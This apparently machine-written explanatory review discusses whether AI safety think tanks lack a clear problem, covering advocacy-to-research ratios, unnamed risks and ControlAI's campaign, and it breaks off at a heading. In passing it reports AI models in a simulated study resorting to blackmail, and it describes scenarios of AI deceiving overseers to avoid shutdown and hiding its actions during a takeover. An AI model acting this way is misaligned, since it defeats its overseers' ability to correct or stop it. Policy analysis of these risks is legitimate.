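# AI safety think tanks and the criticism that they lack a clear problem: what is alleged, what causes it, and what has helped other policy research organisations

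## What AI safety think tanks do, and what a clear problem would look like

AI safety think tanks study how governments and companies could prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and try to get their conclusions adopted. These harms range from a terrorist using an AI model to make a pathogen to people losing control of AI systems altogether. Staff write papers, brief officials, comment on draft rules and train newcomers. Critics, many of whom work in the same field, accuse these organisations of promoting agendas that don't address a specific technical or institutional problem. Whether the accusation is fair depends partly on what think tanks are expected to do, which people disagree about.

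### A label that stretches

The United Nations Development Programme defines think tanks as organisations that regularly do research and advocacy on public policy. This definition is loose, but tighter ones tend to exclude organisations that are widely called think tanks. Stone (2007), in *Recycling Bins, Garbage Cans or Think Tanks*, calls "think tank" a "very elastic term". The phrase dates from the Second World War, when it meant the sealed rooms where military planners worked. By the 1960s English speakers were using it for independent research institutes, and it is now also applied to charities with a research arm, such as Oxfam, to the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that compares their policies) and to units inside political parties. Independence from government is not a reliable test, since many Chinese think tanks are part of the state and political parties set up many of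 the German ones. Stone suggests that organisations like the label partly because it helps them when they approach donors.

Scholars have tried to impose some order. The best-known attempt is Kent Weaver's from 1989, which James McGann, who compiled a yearly index of think tanks, summarises in Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*. Weaver distinguished three types:

- Academic institutes, or "universities without students", employ scholars, live mostly on private money and publish book-length studies.
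- Contract researchers also employ scholars, but they write shorter reports for the government agencies that pay them, and those agencies largely determine what gets studied.
- Advocacy organisations put their own spin on existing research, usually from a firm political position, and sell the result hard.

The most important difference here is who chooses the research question. Scholars at academic institutes choose their own, contract researchers get theirs from clients, and advocacy organisations start with questions already set by their cause. One would therefore expect academic institutes to be the most vulnerable to the criticism that they lack a clear problem.

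Few organisations are pure cases, though. Wellstead and Howlett (2021), in *Re-Thinking Think Tanks*, complain that the label "think tank" covers both the Brookings Institution, with a budget of $117 million in 2017 and more than 300 employees, and a small research shop at a state university. They would rather sort organisations by whether they produce knowledge, spread it, or get somebody to use it. That suits AI safety better than Weaver's scheme, because a single AI safety organisation often does all three.

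### The AI safety part of the sector in 2026

The commonly cited figure of about 45 organisations and 500 people comes from McAleese (2025). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations doing "non-technical" AI safety work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy rather than research on the AI systems themselves. Its table has 45 entries and 489 full-time equivalents, up from McAleese's estimate of roughly 100 in 2022.

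The table covers more than think tanks. It includes the European AI Office (50 people), the UK's AI Security Institute (25) and its American counterpart (10), all government bodies, as well as policy staff at OpenAI and DeepMind and a grant-maker, then called Open Philanthropy. Without those six, 39 organisations with 369 people remain, among them PauseAI, which organises protests. The table also omits RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI, which belong on any list of AI policy think tanks. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed what fraction of each staff worked on AI safety. One commenter thought dozens of organisations were missing. Another, a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, objected to the centre's count of 25 people because they thought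 perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

There is also no agreed border between AI safety and neighbouring fields. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, treats AI Safety and AI Ethics as two of six separate factions. But McAleese's table includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which have long worked on the harms AI already causes. The field's own directory, introduced in *Map of AI Safety v2*, has 16 categories, none of them called "think tank". Organisations that would accept the name are listed under governance, strategy, advocacy and forecasting.

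The evidence for 2025 supports only a rough estimate of a few hundred people in a few dozen organisations, and by late 2026 the number is surely higher. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 announcement from the field's largest funder (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes encouraging existing grantees to raise their ambitions. The field is still small. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, compares it with climate policy, where the UN climate convention alone had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers by 2025.

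In the United States, the main research organisations are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the parts of RAND that work on emerging risks, and the two institutes missing from McAleese's table. Other American groups, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mostly advocate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent two decades on technical research before turning to policy and public outreach. Britain has GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several university centres in Oxford and Cambridge. In continental Europe, SaferAI and CeSIA are based in France and the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, while the Simon Institute focuses on diplomats and the UN.

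GovAI's work shows how varied these products are. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million that year, nearly double the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its researchers published papers on biological weapons risk, on regulating companies that modify other companies' models, on how AI tools affect lawyers' productivity, and on the cost of building data centres, which is about the same in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. They also advised AI companies on their own safety frameworks. One researcher served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and others went on secondment to a British ministry and to the OECD. GovAI also trains people through three-month fellowships, for which 18,000 applied in 2025. It has since opened a permanent office in Washington and hopes to expand its US policy research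 team from five people to dozens (GovAI, 2026).

In Weaver's terms, GovAI is an academic institute that also does consultancy and teaching. It describes its 2025 research as covering "a wide range of topics", more so than in earlier years. University centres range just as widely. In April 2026, for example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published work on verifying semiconductor manufacturing and on the role of investors in AI governance. This is the kind of breadth the critics mean, but it doesn't prove that the research lacks a clear problem, since each paper might address a definite one.

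### Two things people mean by "agenda-setting"

"Setting agendas" can mean getting officials, journalists and voters to pay attention to an issue. This public agenda-setting is ordinary think tank work. McGann's list of think tank functions in the Brookings chapter includes floating trial proposals and educating policymakers, the media and the public. The head of CeSIA thinks AI safety organisations do far too little public agenda-setting. As one measure, he cites the number of sitting members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, which rose from a handful in early 2023 to 40 by mid-2026.

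The other meaning concerns the organisation's own research agenda: the questions it chooses to study, and in what order.

Research agendas and public agendas call for nearly opposite habits. Researchers prize novelty, but an issue reaches the public agenda when several people who seem independent of one another keep raising it, so a campaigner who changed topic every month would achieve little. When a critic says that a think tank "promotes an agenda", it therefore matters which kind is meant. Pressing ministers to take loss of control seriously is open promotion, and a critic who dislikes it is objecting to the message or to advocacy in general. Publishing forty papers that nobody can connect to any harm or decision is a fault in the research agenda, even if the organisation never promotes anything.

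A theory of change connects the two. It is the series of steps by which an organisation expects its work to affect the world. CeSIA's head gives an unusually explicit one, in which a policymaker first learns that serious people are worried, then becomes convinced, then starts to push for safety, and finally pushes for it even when it hurts them politically. The think tank's job is to move policymakers through these steps. GovAI has two theories of change. Its analysis is supposed to leave decision-makers better informed, and its training programmes are supposed to relieve the shortage of expertise in the institutions where they work. Both organisations' theories are reasonable, but a theory of change can include every step and still leave open which problem the better-informed official is going to solve.

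### A test for a clear problem

To keep the discussion honest, it helps to fix what "a clear problem" would mean. The following four-part test of problem focus is this reference's own. None of the critics proposed it, and some might reject it. A piece of work has problem focus if the people doing it can point to:

1. a named harm or institutional failure;
2. someone able to act on it;
3. evidence that would show it growing or shrinking;
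4. a way to tell when the work is done.

"The governance of open models" is an example of a research subject that fails on all four counts. Open models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone may download, so the developer cannot take them back. The harm might be biological misuse, cyberattacks, the loss of any means to correct a flaw after release or, for people who favour open models, the concentration of power that comes from restricting them. Depending on the harm, the person able to act could be a developer, a legislator, an export-control official or the company that hosts the files. No measurement would show "the governance of open models" getting worse, and there is no point at which the work would be finished.

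AI safety can be an important field and still need to be divided into specific problems. One example is "No agency checks, before release, whether a downloadable model would help an amateur make a pathogen", and work that GovAI published in 2025 shows what evidence for it might look like. Luca Righetti, then a researcher there, asked what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, as his reviewers' own forecasts confirmed, but critics can see which numbers to dispute.

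One example of a clear problem is "no law requires DNA synthesis companies to screen orders". These companies make genetic sequences and ship them to customers, and screening means checking both the sequence and the buyer. Without it, someone with no access to a dangerous pathogen could order the pieces. A legislature can act on this. Progress could be measured by the share of suppliers that screen and the number of deliberately suspicious test orders that get through. The work ends when a law is in force, which had not happened as of mid-2026. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives screening as the standard example of a cheap, long-advocated measure that governments had still not made compulsory, even though the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions it. A weak law with no inspectors would satisfy the fourth part of the test, the end point, even if test orders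 kept getting through, so the third part, the measure of progress, has to stay in use after the bill passes.

The contrast makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because DNA screening is an old proposal that many people have already refined, and most subjects start out vague. When GovAI began in 2016, the most impressive AI systems played board games and Atari, and its director now calls its founding premise speculative. Anyone who applied the four questions then might well have shut it down. An organisation that chose its work only by this test would also drift towards whatever is easy to count. The test is therefore a poor guide to which subjects matter most, but a fairer guide to whether work that has gone on for years has identified anything specific to change.

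Forecasting is harder to classify because only some forecasts are tied to a specific decision. Several AI regulations apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and GovAI researchers forecast how many models would exceed various such thresholds through 2028. A regulator choosing a threshold needs an estimate like this. But much of Epoch AI's published work, for example, tracks trends in computing power, cost and capability without reference to a particular decision. It doesn't specify a harm or an actor and has no natural end, so on a literal reading it doesn't address a clear problem.

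That seems the wrong verdict, because forecasts and trend data often provide the evidence that someone else's problem needs to meet the third part of the test. Nobody asks a statistics office which decision its inflation figures are for. But almost any essay about the future could claim the same exemption, so a sensible condition would be that the forecasters can name people who use the work and say what those people would do differently if the number were twice as high. Inflation figures easily meet this condition because central banks act on them. Whether AI forecasts meet it will vary from one publication to the next, and can be checked in each case.

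Critics of AI safety think tanks seldom use the words "problem focus". They make four complaints, which tend to get run together even though the cures can conflict: a think tank that took commissions from ministries would get closer to real decisions, and would also let whoever pays choose the subject. The complaints are these:

- The research is too many steps away from any decision that an official or a company is going to make.
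- Organisations whose staff privately worry about catastrophe do not name that risk in public.
- Solutions come before anyone has shown a problem, much as in the "garbage can" model of organisations, where ready-made answers drift about until a question turns up.
- Funders choose the subjects, a special case of Stone's wider doubt that think tanks serve the public interest rather than private ones.

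## The criticism that research is too far from any decision

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a ten-person group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. Writing as Mass Driver (2025), in *We're Not Advertising Enough*, he argued that American AI governance employs too many researchers, and that most of what they write is too abstract to affect anyone with power over AI companies. His argument has five premises:

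1. AI is dangerous largely because its developers have bad incentives, and the people involved already understand this.
2. Governments can change those incentives, but only if somebody persuades them to. Persuasion is therefore the central task, and research is support work.
3. Support work is worth little when it has few people to support.
4. Its effect also weakens with every extra step between the work and the developers' incentives.
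5. The United States has three to four researchers for every advocate, and most of the research is several steps away.

He concludes that as many researchers as possible should become advocates, and that the rest should write things advocates can use.

### Why policies need salesmen

A company that releases a risky model keeps most of the profit, while everybody shares the danger. Green-Lowe thinks companies and officials already know this, so another paper explaining it would change little. In his view, technical safety research is different because engineers want AI systems that follow instructions and will adopt a good technique without much persuasion. Policy proposals have no such ready users, because the companies that stand to lose will fight them and the officials who might adopt them are busy.

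He illustrates this with a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year across six policy areas, each with 20 topics, and each topic with 25 live proposals. That leaves one hour a year per proposal, or more realistically 20 to 30 minutes after interruptions. His own meetings suggested that officials lacked basic information. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is, which takes no new research to answer.

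The criticism is weakest in assuming that advocates already know what to ask for. Green-Lowe defends this assumption elsewhere in his seven-part series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He wants developers to have to check with somebody, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before deploying a billion-dollar model. He estimates that his group's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. By comparison, a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion, even at only $1 million per life. But the calculation holds only if the law lowers the risk by that much, and a sceptical official would want research on whether it does.

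### How he counted

Green-Lowe found 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn and sorted people by job title. He counted anyone called a "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and anyone called a "communications director", "engagement specialist" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations do.

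He excluded technical AI safety researchers, government employees, professors with no link to a policy institute, most students, people who recruit or raise money for the field, and anyone who would leave AI entirely to private companies. He also excluded Epoch AI's 22 staff, who mostly study trends, and the ten people at his own group, which most of AI safety's institutional donors had refused to fund.

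Counting Epoch's staff as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0, and counting his own staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1. Adding three British organisations, which have 64 research posts between them and do work that would often apply in America, would take the ratio to 4.8. In each case, researchers would still outnumber advocates by more than three to one.

A bigger worry is that job titles can misrepresent the work people do. The GovAI researcher who served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice would count as a researcher under this method, though that role was to help write rules for AI companies. A communications director may spend the whole week publicising papers.

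Green-Lowe anticipated this objection. He supposes that all 200 researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. They would then be spending 20 people's time to do the work of 10 professionals. That would leave the equivalent of roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly three to one.

Both the 10% and the half are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If researchers were half as effective as professional advocates, they would need to spend 48% of their time on advocacy for the two sides to balance. If they were equally effective, they would still need to spend 36%.

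His reasons for the discount are sensible enough. Full-time advocates get to practise their pitch, can justify paying for an office near the Capitol, and tend to like meeting strangers. But in some settings, being a researcher is an advantage. The head of CeSIA, who largely agrees with Green-Lowe, admits in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that pure advocacy organisations hit a "glass ceiling" in international institutions, and that his invitations depend partly on CeSIA looking like a serious technical organisation.

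Outsiders can't easily check the count, because Green-Lowe didn't publish his list. Some of the organisations on it prefer not to advertise their interest in catastrophic risk, and he feared that naming people would distract from his point. He offered to share the list case by case with people who wrote to him under their real names and, if he didn't know them, joined a video call. He also says anyone could rebuild it in a few hours, though they would be relying on their own snap judgements, instead of his, about who works on AI governance. A second count by somebody else would be useful because he had an interest in the answer. He was open about this, and the series opens with an appeal for donations to his group.

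### From level 0 to level 4

Green-Lowe measures how far a piece of work is from a decision by counting the steps between it and a change in AI developers' incentives. He compares much governance research to training for a marathon by learning HTML, which might help the runner choose a faster web browser, which would let them read more reviews of running shoes and so buy a better pair.

| Level | Kind of work | Green-Lowe's examples |
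|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government action | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Politics | Meeting officials; lawsuits; boycotts; a letter urging California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company |
| 2 | Drafting | Model laws, treaties and standards; opinion polls; surveys of existing AI rules |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing over how much computation should trigger a rule; proposing that someone monitor large-scale computing, without drafting the rule |
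| 4 | Theorising | Overviews of AI risks; general predictions; frameworks for sorting policy options |

Green-Lowe would like most of the field to work at level 1, with perhaps 10% or 20% at level 2. As long as there are only about 60 advocates, he doubts that anyone should write level 3 commentary full time. He told one reader that he isn't committed to the exact number of levels, only to the claim that the field works at too high a level.

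Green-Lowe's level 4 examples include two well-known papers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* spends about six of its 55 pages on what to do, and it recommends legal liability for developers without choosing a liability regime. The other is the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. Green-Lowe calls these papers excellent scholarship but complains that no advocate could use them to ask for something in a meeting.

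He spends longest on a 73-page paper that RAND published in May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He proposed the project himself, and his team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at three routes:

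- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads.
- A combination of engineered pathogens could in principle kill nearly everyone, though AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- Ordinary climate change would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

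An AI system would also need the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed.

Green-Lowe objects that the paper mostly recommends further research. Where it suggests action, such as cutting nuclear stockpiles and preparing for pandemics, it doesn't say who should do it or how. That is fair, but the greenhouse gas finding is almost usable. It identifies a class of chemicals and a dangerous quantity, so an environment ministry could start to work out what to restrict. Even then, as Green-Lowe's objection implies, somebody would have to take the finding to the ministry.

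RAND also does other kinds of AI work besides the extinction paper. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addresses governments and developers directly, though some of its advice, such as "fostering robust safety cultures", would be hard to put in a bill. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) is more specific. It points decision-makers to measures that don't need the federal government, and suggests legal protection for researchers as one near-term fix, which Green-Lowe would probably call level 3.

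### What a paper can do that an accountant can't

The third premise is that support work needs a large team to support. If 1,000 construction workers have a year to fill 300 acres with houses, one full-time surveyor is well worth having, but if there are only two workers, it would be absurd to make one of them a full-time surveyor. Green-Lowe makes the same point with the example of an accountant for a one-person taco stand.

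However, an hour of an accountant's work helps one business once, while any number of people can use the same paper, including people who don't work in AI safety. This happened with one of Green-Lowe's level 4 examples, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford brief from December 2023 that catalogues the risks and benefits of open models. A few months later, a trade association for software companies, SIIA (2024), cited it in a submission to NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. A presidential order had required NTIA to analyse the benefits and risks of these models, so a catalogue of them was a reasonable thing to send. NTIA's report goes through the benefits and risks category by category.

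The footnote in the lobbyist's submission shows that the relevant "core team" is larger than the 60 or so people on Green-Lowe's list, since it also includes agency staff and the industry's own lobbyists. It doesn't prove that the brief changed anybody's mind. Green-Lowe rates such submissions only a little above posting a paper on a website, the difference being that at least one official has to skim them.

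Reuse also supports Green-Lowe's case in one way, because if advocates can use existing papers for years, there is less need to write new ones. He made roughly this point in reply to a reader, saying that the first study of which curable diseases are neglected could help a million health workers, while the 200th study of AI risk can help only 60 advocates. The argument is weaker if papers go out of date quickly. Green-Lowe accepts that a legal threshold set in computing power might make no sense within a few years, in which case somebody will have to do the research again.

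In his series, he also models the value of the field's work as something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If each grows in proportion to the number of people working on it, the best division of a fixed staff is half and half, and going from 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates to about 129 of each would raise the product by 48%. But he wants more advocates than researchers. To justify that with this formula, he must also assume that doubling the researchers would improve the ideas by less than doubling the advocates would increase the power of the advocacy. That seems likely in a field where many papers cover the same ground, but it could be false for a new kind of risk that hardly anyone has studied.

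### Is political will the bottleneck?

In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA restated the argument for a broader audience. He thinks there should be closer to one advocate per researcher, "maybe even" three, and he tells readers to discount his view because his own think tank does advocacy. He also repeats Green-Lowe's figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate, by then more than a year old, and says that only about a fifth of the field's roughly 500 people do advocacy. He appears to have got that fraction by applying Green-Lowe's ratio, which is based on job titles in the United States, to McAleese's worldwide list.

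His main evidence is that known safety measures are going unused. SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, gave its best score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its competitors would have scored 59%. He also cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had estimated the risk of an AI takeover under different levels of political effort: about 45% under roughly present conditions and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. Greenblatt then commented that he now expected a significantly smaller improvement, and the post gives his newer figure as about 19%. That would still cut the risk by more than half, though these are only one forecaster's estimates.

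Other readers disputed the premise. One doubted that current best practices are sufficient, although he agreed that a decent share of researchers outside the top tier should move into advocacy. Another worried that advocates could win laws requiring tests that stop working once AI systems learn continually after release. He also suggested that plans are mostly useful after political opinion has shifted, so they should be ready by then. The head of CeSIA replied that in a crisis officials adopt plans that already have supporters, from people they already trust.

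A third commenter questioned how the CeSIA head had measured the lack of awareness. He had reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". Using an AI model, the commenter found 108 submissions, about 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. The CeSIA head replied that only about nine of the submissions his own tool had flagged discussed extinction or human disempowerment, but he added the 7% figure to his post.

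People in the field had complained about too much theory before, but they meant something different. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field relied too heavily on theoretical argument, by which they meant the philosophical case for AI risk made by writers such as Nick Bostrom, and they wanted more experiments. Eight called the field too insular. Three said it had neglected public outreach and policy.

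These figures are weak evidence of how common each view is, because McLean counted the points that people happened to raise, all of the interviewees already took the risk seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. A handful of interviewees thought the field already spends too much time on theories of impact, which are more or less what Green-Lowe is asking researchers to work on.

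More recently, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* has renewed the charge of insularity, describing a field that for years talked mainly to researchers, executives and the policymakers it had direct access to, and kept the public out. In Green-Lowe's experience, most policymakers had barely heard from the field. Both accounts could be right if the field keeps meeting the same few officials.

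The best evidence that advocates still need research comes from the head of CeSIA, who says the one technical paper he shows policymakers in every presentation is Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" study. In that study, AI models working in simulated companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. He had thought the field had enough demonstrations of this kind, and now says he was wrong. The study proposes no law and would sit far up Green-Lowe's scale, if Green-Lowe counted technical work.

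Advocates also need to know which messages work. A professional policy advocate, commenting on the post, described a randomised trial by Social Change Lab that tested how descriptions of eleven AI harms affected the willingness of about 3,500 participants to act. People raised job loss most readily, but it was among the weakest harms at motivating them to act. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. Green-Lowe puts polling at level 2, so he would not object to this sort of research. But it means that some people employed as researchers are making advocates more effective.

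### Preparing for a government that isn't interested yet

At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, US vice-president JD Vance told the audience that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, considers what a think tank should do in that situation. She advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and isn't responding to Green-Lowe, but she gives what amounts to an answer. She sees three paths:

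- Raise political interest, by making better arguments and spreading them more widely.
- Take the level of interest as given, and develop policies that reduce AI risks while genuinely serving other goals. Her examples are technologies such as faster vaccine development, government teams that monitor AI capabilities, and preparation for crises such as a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks.
- Prepare for the moment when interest rises, for instance by writing blueprints for regulation that no government would pass today.

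Only the first path is advocacy in Green-Lowe's sense. Whittlestone would like the field to pursue all three at once, with different organisations taking different parts.

Green-Lowe's own account of politics supports her third path. He believes that whether a bill passes depends more on the news and the strength of its backers than on its exact quality. In the summer of 2001, for example, Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, but the September 11 attacks led it to set the bill aside. If opportunities come and go like this, it helps to have a draft ready, and keeping one on file until the next opportunity costs much less than keeping a team of lobbyists.

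The head of CeSIA learned a similar lesson when Anthropic's Mythos model briefly drew ministers' attention to AI-enabled hacking. He tried to use the moment but says his organisation was too slow. Next time he wants to already have the analysis and, more importantly, the relationships.

Preparation of this kind mostly means drafting, which Green-Lowe wants more of. He complains of orphaned policies, ideas that researchers have published but nobody is presenting to decision-makers. Many of these also lack a usable text. Whittlestone's argument justifies some level 3 commentary, because people have to argue about where to set a threshold before anyone can draft it. It makes a much weaker case for a general overview of AI risks, which an official would have no time to read during a crisis.

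### Distance and focus

Green-Lowe's scale measures how far a piece of work is from changing developers' incentives, not whether it addresses a clear problem. GovAI's forecast for computing thresholds is level 3 at best, yet it serves a specific decision. Righetti's estimate of deaths from AI-assisted lone attackers would be level 4 because it involves no drafting, yet it concerns a definite harm. A rally whose only demand is that politicians "take AI seriously" is level 1, but that demand is too vague to tell when it has been met.

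The staffing ratio is even weaker evidence about focus. If 50 American researchers became advocates, the ratio would drop from 3.6 to 1.4, but the remaining researchers' papers would be no more or less precise. The ratio is evidence that the field under-invests in persuasion. A think tank that employed only researchers could still work only on well-defined problems, although it would depend on others to take up the results.

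Green-Lowe's reading of individual papers is more relevant. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares four ways of developing tests for AI models and gives criteria for choosing between them. He couldn't find in it which politicians should act, or what should happen if developers chose the tests that suited their marketing. Like the RAND paper and the overview of catastrophic risks, it fails the second part of the test for problem focus because it doesn't name a particular person or body able to act. He says this is typical of the governance research he has seen, but he picked the examples himself. A random sample of fifty papers, sorted by whether they name someone who could act, would be better evidence about focus than any count of job titles.

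He has two suggestions for researchers who can't or won't become advocates. The first is to move their next paper one level closer to a decision. Someone who has been writing theory could comment on a specific policy, and someone who has been commenting on policies could draft one. The second is to spend 5% of the time a paper took on getting it to somebody with the authority to act on it, which is eight hours for a four-week paper.

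## The criticism that organisations do not name the risk they work on

Many people at AI safety think tanks privately worry that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. The head of CeSIA writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss these risks freely with him obscure them in public. If he is right, some organisations that seem to lack a clear problem have one but choose not to state it.

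An organisation that has no problem to work on has to find one, which could take years, while one that has a problem but doesn't name it could correct the impression in an afternoon by rewriting its website. The two look much the same from outside. Suppose a think tank recommends that AI companies report serious incidents to a government office, and gives no reason beyond "accountability". Its staff may want early warning of AI systems that resist being shut down, or they may just think reporting is good practice. An official can't tell which, so doesn't know whether it would matter if a minister limited the scheme to data breaches.

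Staying quiet about the risk also lets an organisation hide that it hasn't worked out what it is worried about, since it can always claim to be discreet. An outsider with enough time could look up what the staff write under their own names or which open letters they have signed, but a congressional staffer with half an hour a year for each proposal won't.

### Ten organisations and a letter that named nothing

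The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission that around ten civil society organisations wrote for an international consultation. Most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI. The submission referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but didn't identify any of those risks, not even cyberattacks. The organisations wanted it to open discussions, and feared that senior officials who disagreed about a named risk would dismiss it before reading the rest. CeSIA argued for naming the risks and spent two weeks deciding whether to sign. It declined, and sent its own submission that named them.

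He doesn't identify the other organisations, so readers have only his account, but he calls their choice a defensible bet about a specific audience. The letter would fail the first part of the test for problem focus because it doesn't name a harm, though most of its signatories could probably have named one in conversation.

CeSIA itself has made a similar choice. When it redesigned its website, somebody persuaded the team to remove the page on AI risks. Its head now thinks this was a mistake that made CeSIA look a bit more institutional but was harmful in the long term. He also regrets removing a detailed explanation of the risks from the red lines campaign's FAQ.

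A reader of the CeSIA head's post urged him to put the risks back on the website, because a staffer who had just left an alarming briefing might visit the site, find nothing about extinction and conclude that it can't be a serious concern. He replied that 99% of his organisation's impact comes through other channels and that the website is mostly there to open doors. He said the material would return at some point but wasn't a priority. He publicly regrets the omission and is still in no hurry to fix it, which suggests that other organisations may have gradually stopped mentioning the risks without deciding to hide them.

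### Counting words at the UN

CeSIA searched the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue consultation and found "cyber" in 518, about a third. Only 32 mentioned biorisk, 15 mentioned "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people), and one mentioned "takeover". The head of CeSIA interprets the low numbers as a sign of self-censorship.

The search matched exact strings, so it missed submissions that described a risk in other words. The African Union, for example, warned that an AI system might use deception to pass as safe and avoid being shut down. Such cases help explain why a commenter's broader search found 7%.

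The bigger difficulty is that most submitters weren't AI safety organisations. Even if all 45 organisations in McAleese's table had written to the UN about superintelligence, they would have made up only 3% of the submissions. An organisation that has never worried about extinction isn't censoring itself when it leaves extinction out. A fairer test would count how many of the AI safety organisations that responded named the risk their staff worry about most. At least some did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, wrote about AI systems that their developers cannot reliably predict or correct.

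A submission about cyberattacks names a specific harm, and most governments have an agency that can act on it. The count is decent evidence that few of the people who write to the UN about AI are thinking about catastrophe, which matters to anyone trying to get catastrophic risk onto the public agenda, but it is poor evidence that organisations are hiding what they think.

### ControlAI's blunt approach

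In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues that the reticence was never necessary. Alfour devised the Direct Institutional Plan of ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators about the risk of extinction from superintelligence and asks them to support binding regulation. He divides the work into getting attention, informing people, persuading them and getting them to act. In his experience persuasion is the easiest step, because legislators also want to stay alive, but he says most AI policy organisations behave as if it were the hardest. They worry about respectability and the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without embarrassment, so they talk about something other than extinction.

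The "spectre" in his title is the field's habit of finding respectable alternatives to telling people about the risk of extinction. He blames this habit on fear, a preference for overly clever plans, and ties to AI companies. His criticism includes ControlAI's own earlier short campaigns on other subjects, such as deepfakes.

He says that in little more than a year ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, of whom 112 supported its campaign. In January 2026 the campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords, one about extinction risk and the other about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. In the United States, ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and helping citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. It openly names extinction as the problem it works on, and refuses to support measures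 that don't address it, such as a moratorium on data centres.

On these figures, up to three-quarters of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. Alfour says experts had warned him that politicians couldn't hear about extinction, and this result is good evidence that they were wrong. It is weaker evidence about legislators in general, because those who accept a meeting after a cold email are probably more receptive than the rest.

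A commenter on Alfour's essay was less impressed. By the commenter's count, only 35 of the 112 were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, and the others sat in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter looked up five of the MPs and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Alfour's essay treats such testing as one of the distractions. Alfour replied that he hadn't been writing an impact report, and pointed to the briefings and the Lords debates. The head of CeSIA said the results impressed him.

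Green-Lowe has since proposed an eight-step scale for rating policymakers, from "clueless" to "champion". A signature would put a legislator at about the fifth step, "publicly concerned". The three higher steps all require action, and the top two require legislators to make a regular effort or persuade other politicians to join them.

Alfour also made an argument that doesn't depend on results, telling the same commenter that many people consider it dishonest to believe in extinction risk and work at an AI policy organisation without making the belief abundantly clear. Another commenter made a similar charge against ControlAI's deepfakes campaign, guessing that its real purpose had been to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. But any organisation that campaigns on a lesser issue risks this charge, because people who later learn of its larger worry may decide that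 the campaign was a pretext.

### When it makes sense to hold back

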